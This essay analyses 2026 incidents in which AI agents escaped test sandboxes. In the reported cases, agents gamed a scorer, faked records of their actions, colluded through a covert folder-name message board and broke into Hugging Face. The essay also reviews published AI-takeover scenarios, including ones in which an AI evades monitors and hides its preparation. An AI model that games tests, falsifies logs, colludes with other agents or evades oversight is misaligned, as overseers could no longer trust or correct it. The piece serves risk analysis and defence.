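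The models broke in using known techniques, and the gap in the defences was an internet connection that nobody had checked, a misconfiguration with a standard remedy. Defenders might still consider the attacks new in the way that matters, because nobody at Anthropic had expected an exercise to end in a real company's database. Its tests before release had never included an unsolvable exercise with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. But the surprise was what the models were willing to attack, and a list of likely targets would have included none of the victims.

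The evidence is weakest for an AI that is trying not to be noticed. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. The AISI agent did disguise its update and route its traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Both tricks are familiar, and the Tor traffic set off the alarm that exposed the operation. A more careful agent that used a valid password and left nothing unusual behind might never have been found, so the known cases may over-represent clumsy agents. The known cases also all involve targets with an ordinary weakness within reach, so they don't show what the same models would have done if the passwords had been strong, the debug page closed and the connection properly sealed.

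## Checking the forecast where the easy path was closed

Unlike the Claude models, OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had no open internet connection. They got out of their test environment by finding flaws that its defenders did not know about, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This is the most detailed public case of what agents do when the easy ways out are closed.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it.

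The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a software flaw to turn into a working exploit, which it must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, many at the same time, and intended each to work alone in its own sandbox. Like Anthropic, it had switched off the filters that block hacking. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

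The sandboxes had no direct access to the internet, but agents could install software through a package server, an internal store of ready-made code. The server ran on Artifactory, a commercial product, and could fetch packages from outside for the agents, so an agent that wanted to reach the internet had good reason to start there.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The first attempts came during training, when agents lacked what they needed to complete their tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files that it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to make the package server fetch them, but failed and accidentally left a file on the server. On 12 May, another agent, which lacked a protein database, reasoned that other agents might have it and left a note on the server to request a copy. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own.

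| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the package server, partly with the help of other agents' notes |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym use an unknown flaw to become administrators of the server |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, and they let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic knocks out the server. OpenAI discovers the break-in, rebuilds the server and resumes testing |
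| 8–9 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11–13 July | Agents run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and download four private code repositories, until Hugging Face locks them out |
| 19 July | Agents spread through OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets. An alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
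| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and begins cutting off their access |

Once agents could run code on one Hugging Face server, they gained administrator powers over several groups of the company's machines in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this sooner, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. The staff who responded to the 27 June alert worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't appreciate what this meant when testing resumed in July.

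### How new each step was

The agents used known weaknesses for several important steps. They collected credentials that people had left on public websites, including the 14 for Hugging Face and one for an account at another company, where they stored files. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credential for the package server. The agents used it to write their early notes, and later as a starting point for becoming administrators. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine in OpenAI's own systems by adapting an exploit they had found for a Linux flaw that was already public.

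The exposed Hugging Face credentials mattered more than one would expect from their low grade. Agents also tried to open their own accounts, but OpenAI told METR that it had seen none succeed. Without an account that could upload data, the agents would have had no obvious way to deliver the malicious dataset that got them in. They would probably have kept looking for a way, but the actual attack depended on the exposed credentials, a mistake with a standard fix.

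The flaws in the package server were new, but those OpenAI describes were instances of familiar types. In one, the server accepted a forged digital pass with an invalid signature. In another, it processed a package's contents before checking that they were safe. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes for the repaired software that credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws.

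Hugging Face's flaws were also of known types. An attacker could make its dataset-processing system treat part of a settings file as a command. A separate flaw leaked neighbouring memory, as Heartbleed did. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July before it knew whose agents had attacked it, supports this classification. It describes two ways of running code through a malicious dataset, followed by the theft of credentials and movement from one group of servers to the next.

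The message board is the best example of a new combination. When OpenAI rebuilt the package server, it withdrew the shared credential and blocked the flaws it knew about. But agents could still create folders on the server, using only the permissions they needed to install software, and they wrote their messages in the folders' names. Creating folders and listing them were both permitted and harmless on their own, but together they let agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchange discoveries, stolen credentials and, in thousands of small pieces, whole files.

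This grade is open to dispute. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied covert channels, which are hidden ways of passing information between programs that should be separate. By July, some of OpenAI's own staff also knew about the earlier board, much as some people at Equifax knew about the flaw that its attackers used. In May, nobody at OpenAI seems to have considered that a covert channel might connect thousands of test-takers who all had a reason to help one another, so the combination was newest then.

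In another example from OpenAI, an agent linked two public web services, one of which takes screenshots of web pages, to carry data it could not fetch directly. Both services worked as designed.

### What 1,200 agents did together

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the new message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

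They began with a much simpler cheat. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym generated its flags from a default secret value, so agents could calculate the correct flag for any task without hacking anything. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, says the agents had this cheat within four hours. It would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any attempt that had not used the named flaw.

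Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Some tried to swap the software they had to attack for an easier version. Others tried to alter the record of their actions or interfere with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents' shared mistake also shows that copies of one model can have the same blind spot, which in this case led them towards more elaborate methods.

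Some of this work required agents to cooperate. An agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer works. Agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the message board when the scorer ran. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets volunteered to submit first, and one of their submissions returned the beginning of the command that starts the scorer.

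Other volunteers agreed to crash the software they were supposed to attack, to see whether the easier version would load in its place. If it didn't, they would almost certainly fail their own tasks. One agent with a large budget left hesitated over a similar request, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" after deciding that its chances were already close to zero.

The agents often cooperated clumsily. They set off false alarms and had to apologise, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. METR could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. By 13 July, the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

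The sacrificial experiments come closest to a new kind of attack, though "a new combination of known methods" seems a fairer description. Test designers normally assume that test-takers learn nothing more once they have handed in an answer, and that none will give up a mark to help strangers. The agents broke both assumptions, so a test designer could reasonably call the attack new. But people have sat exams to memorise the questions for later test-takers, and AI safety researchers had discussed collusion between copies of a model for years.

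The record tampering is easier to grade. Agents learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small tests of this. Rootkits like Stuxnet's work on the same principle.

OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions from Hugging Face, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure their tasks had no solution. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most were interested in both. About 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records. METR had no time to check these classifications closely.

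This disagreement affects how worrying the attack was, because an agent that learns to fool the scorer could cheat on every task, while one that steals an answer has cheated on only one. It doesn't change any of the grades, since the agents used the same weaknesses either way.

METR's investigation had several limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the training incidents in May and the spread through OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nearly all the material dates from 7 July or later. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

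The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Without that access, METR could describe the agents' actions but could not test explanations for them.

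### Why the agents turned to unusual routes

The best clue to the cause is which tasks the agents were working on. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700).

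Many of the 198 tasks are probably impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that the named flaw can't be exploited in 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. That is more than the 22 per cent of tasks that OpenAI found unsolved, possibly because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. Models may therefore have passed some of the tasks where the named flaw can't be exploited.

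OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when allowed to reason for longer. Both findings fit a simple explanation. An agent has little reason to look elsewhere when its task is solvable. If the task is impossible, the agent runs out of legitimate ideas, tries the obvious shortcuts, and then reaches the unusual routes if it has budget left.

In Anthropic's incidents, the Claude models were also stuck, but their connection was open and they used basic methods. Being stuck may lead an agent to abandon the intended task, but it may need a new method to get out only if the sandbox is closed. This comparison is only suggestive because it involves two developers and different models.

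Neither of OpenAI's figures proves that being blocked causes agents to try new kinds of attack. The message board was a place to ask for help, and agents that could solve their tasks had little to ask. The 93 per cent figure therefore partly reflects which agents needed help. Most of the discussion was also not about new attacks.

Longer reasoning also gives an agent more chances to come across the message board. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding the board in each hour of work, its chance of having found it is about 10 per cent after 10 hours (1 − 0.99^10) and about 40 per cent after 50 hours. Participation would rise steeply with effort even if the agent became no more desperate or inventive. Agents with impossible tasks probably also worked for longer, which makes it hard to separate the two causes.

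The agents also influenced one another, so the 700 attackers certainly did not all decide independently. More than 90 per cent of the agents already active on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face. One admitted that the attack was outside its task, but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Only the first of those reasons concerns being blocked.

Most of the agents with tasks that no model had solved probably never joined the board. If 20,000 agents ran, the lowest number that fits METR's "tens of thousands", and OpenAI divided the tasks evenly among them, about 4,400 had such a task. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from that group, nearly three-quarters of the group did not join.

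Training is a rival explanation. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had rewarded agents for going out of bounds. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social network with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had far more control over the machine than it needed, used that control to change the time, and was rewarded. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

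In another case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded for that too. Ward and colleagues deliberately created the same pressures in their arithmetic puzzle, whereas OpenAI had not planned them.

OpenAI had also trained the research model while the first message board was running. By July, its agents may have been repeating something that had worked before, which would have required little invention. If so, they might have probed the package server even on tasks they could solve.

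A later experiment shows that impossible tasks alone do not explain why a model attacks the surrounding systems. OpenAI measured how often a model does this while taking ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The tasks were no easier, so what the agent has been told must also matter a great deal.

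A direct test would give the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with equal budgets and no other agents to talk to, and then grade any actions that broke the rules. Neither report describes such a test. Without one, the July incident makes it likely but not certain that blocked tasks and long effort lead agents to use newer methods.

### Two readings of the break-in

Two security commentaries agree that the techniques were not new but differ on what was. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from a security training organisation, calls the techniques "mundane" because leaked credentials combined with zero-days are a familiar way into a company's systems. It identifies the new element as an agent putting the steps together without supervision. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, from a maker of security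 software, also finds nothing new in the techniques but sees a change in their speed and scale.

OpenAI focuses more on the attacker. It argues that defenders should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, moves one step at a time, or is limited by human attention. Agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. But it also says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that basics such as strong authentication and minimal permissions matter as much as ever.

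The SANS reading explains the Hugging Face half of the incident well. Agents got in through leaked credentials and known types of flaws, then moved between machines using passwords and keys they found along the way. Short-lived credentials and narrow permissions would have stopped much of this, whether the intruder was a person or an AI.

That reading is less helpful for understanding how the agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox. The SANS author relied on the first disclosures, from 16 and 21 July, which did not describe the message board or the experiments with the scorer. The author also justifies the commentary's calm tone by saying that the strongest models solve only about 10 to 20 per cent of exploitation tasks. OpenAI's figures imply that its models had together solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks at least once. The two numbers measure different things, but the second is more relevant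 to an attacker who can run thousands of attempts.

OpenAI's interpretation explains why repairing the package server did so little to keep agents off the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Within a day, agents were back on the internet through a different weakness in the same product. A human intruder might eventually have done the same, but thousands of agents trying everything the server could do got through much faster.

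Both OpenAI and Hugging Face have reasons to stress how sophisticated the attack was, since a failed defence is easier to excuse against a formidable attacker. The SANS author warns that OpenAI's disclosure also advertises its models. METR can't settle whether the attack's sophistication was overstated, because its remit excluded the strength of the safeguards and the accuracy of OpenAI's report. The types of flaw are harder to exaggerate, and they support the lower grades.

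Neither reading explains why one agent gave up a plan that would have taken less effort than most of what the agents were doing. Some of them had access to a working email account through an application they had broken into, and this one considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked for consent on the message board, but another agent objected that the email would be social engineering. The first agent dropped the idea, while hundreds of others went on breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

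In the UK institute's tests that same month, a Mythos 5 agent sent phishing emails without asking anyone. The ordinary routes an agent will take therefore depend on the model as well as on what defenders have left open. An attacker with odd scruples may pass over an easy weakness for reasons unrelated to effort.

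## Asking whether an attempt to take power would follow the same pattern

The agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to do well on tests, which only required getting into a system and taking something. An AI seeking lasting power over people would also have to gain control of money, factories or weapons, hold on to them against governments that would fight back once they noticed, and keep running while people tried to switch it off. It isn't obvious that an ordinary weakness, such as a password left in an old script, would help it do any of this.

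Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, reports that AI agents have already broken into systems and out of closed environments. He considers full escape from human control and infiltration of an organisation from within still hypothetical, though perhaps not for long. An attempt to take power would probably involve escape or infiltration, so the evidence about it consists mostly of arguments and invented scenarios. The scenarios are still useful because anyone writing one has to explain how the AI gets from one step to the next, and we can rate those steps on the same four-grade scale as real attacks.

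### Scenarios with unheard-of technology

The best-known scenario comes from a 2008 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), titled *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. An AI with only an internet connection learns to predict how proteins fold well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then pays, blackmails or fools someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The proteins form a crude machine that takes instructions and builds better machines, until the AI has molecular-scale factories.

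The protein design and the self-improving machine would be new to any defender. The steps between them are ordinary, an online order and a person who takes a bribe or believes a lie. Laboratories that checked their customers and orders carefully might stop the plan without understanding what the proteins were for.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect an AI to begin by paying people, blackmailing them with stolen secrets or hacking critical infrastructure. As evidence that an AI can raise money, they cite a language model with an account on X that asked for funds to hire a server. The model now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency, which its audience donated.

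The book also tells a long story about an AI called Sable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the legal website Lawfare, lists the main events. Sable gets around its safety measures, steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence, an AI smarter than all of humanity together, and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves.

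In both scenarios people give the AI an ordinary way in, and in one of them the strangest technology appears only after the AI, Sable, has done enormous harm. So even writers who expect an AI to use unheard-of methods describe an early stage in which familiar defences would matter.

### What the chess argument can prove

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, though they don't claim to know what it would invent. When the chess program Stockfish plays a human, predicting that it will win is an "easy call", but predicting its moves is a "hard call". They argue that even an AI about as clever as a human genius would win, since it could copy itself and think much faster than people do.

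The argument has three premises: the AI's aims conflict with ours, it is far better than we are at the contest, and the better player reliably wins that kind of contest. The first is given for a misaligned AI that wants power, but the other two are open to dispute.

Humanity would start with control of the power stations, the chip factories, the soldiers and the off switch, so a more capable AI could still lose, just as a strong chess player who gives up a queen at the start can lose to a mediocre one. Kraus makes a similar objection when he writes that "intelligence is not the same as power". He points to places in the Sable story where people could have made things harder for the AI. Developers could have become alarmed when the model began to think in a language they couldn't read. They could have guarded its weights better, laboratories could have tightened their security, and cheap AI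 models could have checked Sable's memory and messages for signs of a plot.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The comparison assumes that the AI already has its new weapons, but it is unclear whether it could develop them in time. They answer that a superintelligence would run simulations, extract more from existing data than people can, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that it would make something like a self-copying microscopic factory easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

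If all three premises are true, the AI would win and people couldn't predict how, but it wouldn't necessarily do anything new. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can list every legal move at each turn, so the chess program Stockfish never plays a move that its opponent couldn't have named. The opponent loses by failing to see what the moves will lead to in combination.

On the four-grade scale, a win like that is at most a new combination, because the rules of chess are complete and leave no room for a new kind of attack. The earlier example from computer security shows even more plainly that a path can be unpredictable without being new. The company has 200 places where a known weakness could appear, and the defender can't predict which one an intruder will find, although all 200 are on the defender's list.

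We don't know all the rules of the physical world as we do those of chess, which Spectre showed on a small scale, so Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that chess understates their case. But they would then need three premises that the chess argument doesn't supply, namely that there are undiscovered methods powerful enough to decide the conflict, that the AI would master them before it needed to act, and that they would serve it better than the familiar methods available at the time. There is reason to doubt the third, because even very skilled human attackers seldom use their best inventions where something simpler will do.

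The chess argument is also hard to test, because a forecast that names no moves can't be wrong about any of them. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* among the book's critiques. "Unfalsifiable" fits the chess argument, but it fits the book's account of an AI's first steps less well, because people can watch for blackmail and hacking.

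### Simple plans that nobody expects

*The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, a 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that people couldn't predict an AGI's winning plan but argues that the plan wouldn't need exotic technology. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The post points out that early chess computers judged positions much as people had since the eighteenth century and discovered no new openings, yet they won with moves that often looked ugly.

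In the post's example of a winning plan, someone takes a phone call offering free mayonnaise and a day later has joined a cult that is breaking into an armory in Mexico. People could try this, but nobody does because it seems idiotic. An AI that understood people well enough might know which of a thousand idiotic plans would work. Phone calls, cults and burglary are all familiar, so such a plan would again be a new combination of known methods.

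Commenters disputed the post's account of chess history. One replied that the old programs played ugly moves because of their limitations, and won because people couldn't calculate as far ahead. Newer programs play moves that experts find beautiful. By this reasoning, an AI would win with recognisable strategies carried out almost without error. That is closer than the post's own view to the answer that an AI would use ordinary weaknesses.

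Others defended the post with examples from games. People who compete to finish a video game as fast as possible often play in a way that looks insane to a casual player. A computer that worked through every position with a few chess pieces found a forced win that takes 262 moves. But another commenter pointed out that the video game tricks usually come from long practice on a perfect copy of the game. An AI can practise on a copy of a program, but it has no such copy of a government or an army.

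The mayonnaise plan also depends on many people behaving as predicted. One commenter expected an AI to avoid plans that random events could upset, and they could easily upset a plan that relies on manipulating a whole network of people. An AI with that preference would rather rent servers and sign contracts.

### Takeover by ordinary break-ins

In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014), MIRI asked LessWrong's readers for alternatives to the protein scenario. It wanted ways an AI could go from a computer with an internet connection to "controlling substantial physical resources", preferably with technology that ordinary scientists would expect within 15 years (by 2029).

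The most relevant reply proposed a chain of break-ins. The AI tries to exploit a published software flaw on as many computers as it can. It searches each one it takes over for passwords, details of other flaws, and the keys that software companies use to sign their products. Eventually it reaches a programmer's machine at a large company and sends out a software update that gives it control of every computer that installs it. After enough of these attacks, it can get into nearly any computer. It uses the computers it controls to think, suppress news of its existence, and run factory robots.

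The early steps had precedents when the reply appeared, and there are better ones now. Stuxnet's makers used stolen signing certificates. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face's systems with credentials they found along the way, and a Claude agent tried to slip malicious code into an update. None of these cases came close to control of most of the world's computers, and the last part of the chain, with the hidden news and the robots, has no precedent.

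A sceptic in the same discussion said the main difficulty is that operating a system is far harder than damaging it from outside. Stuxnet reportedly wrecked a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but nobody could have used it to run the Iranian nuclear programme and build weapons. An AI that only wanted to cause chaos might manage with ordinary break-ins, but one that wanted lasting power would need machines and people to keep working for it.

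Several replies described legal ways for the AI to gain power. It could build a successful business, run popular blogs, take freelance jobs under thousands of names, or give advice so good that everyone who ignored it fell behind. It could wait 50 years if necessary, because it would have little reason to reveal itself early. Others answered that competition law would restrain a company that grew too powerful, and that a chief executive can negotiate a merger but can't tell scientists to mass-produce nerve gas. Such limits on what a company or executive can do work only while other people are there to refuse.

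Some readers thought the request was an invitation to tell scary stories. One wrote a parody set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, takes over the accounts of every large company and so conquers the world. The story is absurd because only the AI has technology from the future. Kraus finds the same fault in the Sable story.

### Takeover by numbers

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AIs wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. He first repeats the usual argument, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a superintelligence could out-plan, out-hack and out-invent everybody. He then sets that argument aside and assumes AIs that can do whatever a skilled person can do from a computer.

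His argument rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He supposes that the first human-level AI needs 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 calculations a second to run. The computers that trained it could then run it for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

which is about 300 million years. Its owner could use that computing to run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the membership of the US armed forces.

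The result depends heavily on the training figure. If a human-level AI took a thousandth as much computing power to train and the same amount to run, its owner could run only about 300,000 copies for a year, which is closer to the workforce of a very large company than to a rival civilisation. Karnofsky expects the number to grow in any case, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power.

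He describes the AIs using familiar methods. They find security holes in the servers they run on, and fake the records so that they seem to be working for their owners. They make money by trading and doing research. They recruit people with lies, threats, or honest offers of better treatment after the AIs have won. Those people rent buildings and servers in their own names, creating an "AI headquarters" that looks like an ordinary human business. Because it is legally human property, the authorities may be slow to recognize what it is.

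Only the final stage might need something new. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could build huge amounts of military equipment, infiltrate computers worldwide, or develop extremely powerful weapons. New weapons are only one of these options, so his account leaves open whether the decisive step would require anything new.

He doesn't think limiting the number of AIs would remove the danger. In that world, anyone who rented enough computers could create many more, so a single escaped AI could start with a few copies and a few human helpers. The group might look to outsiders like a small trading firm.

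His weakest assumption is that all the AIs cooperate. He openly starts from it and leaves the reasons for later. Kraus objects that billions of capable AI agents might exist when a superintelligence appears, and that some of them could help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side. Kraus thinks alignment may be easier than they expect, and that it may not have to be perfect to prevent collusion among so many agents.

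### Authority that people grant

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk at an alignment workshop, Christiano (2023) describes the route to catastrophe he considers most likely. In his scenario, AIs already run warehouses, factories and data centres before anything goes wrong. They also write most computer code, conduct complicated lawsuits and make most trades, and they would fight a war if one broke out. People increasingly judge them by results because no human understands the details any more. AIs also do most of the monitoring of other AIs, including law enforcement.

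An AI in this position doesn't need to break in anywhere. It is like the sales agent from the beginning, except that its managers have already given it the customer database, the bank accounts and the job of checking the logs. The difficulty with Stuxnet doesn't arise either, because the AI already operates the factory.

Christiano doesn't think delegation is bad in itself. Even in the futures he hopes for, AIs acting together could eventually take over, and people are safe because they waited to delegate until they had good reason to believe the AIs wouldn't try. The danger comes from a shared fault that leads most of the best AIs to turn against people together.

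He compares this to a coup. As long as each AI expects the others to stay loyal, rebellion is hopeless and all of them behave. If each expects the others to rebel, joining in is the better choice. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at *G* and loses *L* by joining one that fails. It should join if the chance of success is higher than

*L* / (*G* + *L*).

An AI that stands to lose as much as it could gain would need a better than one-half chance of success for revolt to be worthwhile. That chance depends on how many other AIs join, so a small change in expectations could tip the whole group from obedience to revolt. Christiano says a war, a run of strange failures, or open appeals from one AI to another could cause this change.

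Something similar happened in July 2026, with much lower stakes, when agents on OpenAI's message board followed one another in joining the attack on Hugging Face. The case shows that joining can spread among copies of a model, but those agents were pursuing test scores, so it doesn't show that copies would join a revolt.

Such a takeover would exploit excess permissions and misplaced trust, which are as ordinary as any weaknesses in this field. In the decisive step, the AIs that are supposed to watch each other would all stop doing so. This would be a new combination to a defender who had checked every system separately, but a defender who has read Christiano could foresee it. Banks have long known that two clerks who are meant to check each other may conspire, and the AI version differs mainly in scale.

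Christiano put the chance of outcomes like these at tens of per cent. He expected strange but smaller failures to come first, such as an AI wrecking the server it runs on. If the problem is real, he also expected good laboratory demonstrations of it beforehand.

### What people concluded from the 2026 incidents

The strange smaller failures have now happened, and people who had already written about takeover mostly saw them as confirming their expectations. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) include the incidents in their account of the year since the book came out. They repeat the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI over the summer.

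Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, relays consciousness researcher Anil Seth's objection to that language. Seth agrees that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" and that testing needs to improve. The objection matters because "civilization" suggests that the agents have a lasting aim of their own, whereas METR found agents preoccupied with how their answers would be scored.

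Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and says the agents were not hacking. He argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict them and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. He is right about OpenAI's failure, but the agents exploited unknown flaws and used other people's credentials, which is hacking. His explanation and the alarming one also involve the same mechanism, a logical path through a badly guarded system, which is what we would expect if a misaligned AI used ordinary weaknesses.

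*The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (2026), by the writer Tomas Pueyo, draws that conclusion directly, saying that an unrestrained AI "will choose the easiest path". He wrote in July, before the investigators' report showed that hundreds of the agents had passed up an easy cheat because they feared a check that did not exist. An AI takes the path that looks easiest to it, and if it misjudges its opponents, that path may be much stranger than the one that is actually easiest.

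Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave the most detailed account of how such an incident could lead to a takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. In her scenario, agents set up a hidden operation on the AI company's own computers, weaken the systems that should detect it and recruit newer, more capable models. The company keeps giving them more of its work until they control how it develops AI. By then, governments and armies may depend completely on those models.

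Cotra thought agents would probably be able to set up the hidden operation within about six months, which is a narrower claim than saying they could take over by then. Her halfway mark was a judgment based on how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how far they went to deceive. None of these factors involved new methods of attack, and her route combined the faked records Karnofsky described with the delegated authority Christiano described. A commenter asked whether she meant nanotechnology, superhuman persuasion, a robot coup or threats with nuclear or biological weapons, and doubted that most of these could be available in six months. Her explanation of the early steps relied on none of them.

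This is evidence about what informed people expect, and they could be wrong. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus accepts that AI carries many real risks but treats extinction by 2030 as fantasy. In *AI #195* (November 2026), Zvi wrote that AIs able to overthrow governments might or might not arrive within a year, and noted that Christiano had gone on Patel's podcast to warn about it.

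### What failure would cost

Unlike a burglar, who can try the next house if a door is locked, an AI that tries to take power and fails may show people that it is misaligned, and they could then shut down every copy. The response to the July incident gives some idea of how people might react, though that attack aimed only to cheat on a test. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that OpenAI paused some or all of its training, and deactivated and encrypted the research model involved. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of AI development. Soares and other campaigners asked the government to investigate, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI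 Security Incident*.

Trying many plans helps an AI less if a failure can expose it. A commenter on the "very stupid" post suggested that an AI could run a dozen foolish plans, since only one has to work. If each plan has a 10 per cent chance of working and failures have no consequences, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72 per cent. If the AI instead tries them one after another, and each failure has an even chance of getting it caught and stopped, the chance of success falls to about 18 per cent.

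An AI trying to take power has good reason to use steps that nobody would count as an attack. Renting a server, earning money, doing a job well and receiving more responsibility all bring it closer to power, and if one of them fails, the AI has revealed nothing. The risk of exposure therefore favours ordinary means, especially lawful ones, during the long period of preparation. A new, untested method that it could use only once looks worse here than it would in a break-in.

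This would also make the preparation hard to see. Alexander expects a real superintelligence to understand that warnings make people act, and to avoid giving any. Christiano worries that developers could accidentally train models to do the same. If they punish every small misdeed they catch, a model may learn not to misbehave, or that misbehaviour only succeeds when it is too big for anyone to correct. He doesn't know which is more likely. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, a penalty moved a model from a cheat the monitor could detect to one it couldn't, which shows that the worse outcome is possible on a very small scale.

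### Defending without a precedent

Companies have decades of break-ins to learn from, but nobody has defended against an AI trying to take over. Much of the Sable story depends on this inexperience. Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies that notice its attacks blame human hackers. In December 2025, Kraus found it implausible that people would respond this way to an AI able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

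The events of 2026 gave some support to both the book and its reviewer. Hugging Face recognised that its attackers were AI agents before anyone knew whose agents they were, and AI companies and campaigners did not ignore the danger. But OpenAI resumed testing in July despite several warnings.

A path to power that has no precedent can surprise defenders even if every step in it is familiar. In Karnofsky's scenario, a bank might check the payments, a landlord the lease and an AI company its own logs, and each might find nothing wrong. Nobody is responsible for checking whether the tenant, the trader and the helpful model are the same AI. This favours the view that a misaligned AI would use new kinds of attack, though only the combination of steps would be new.

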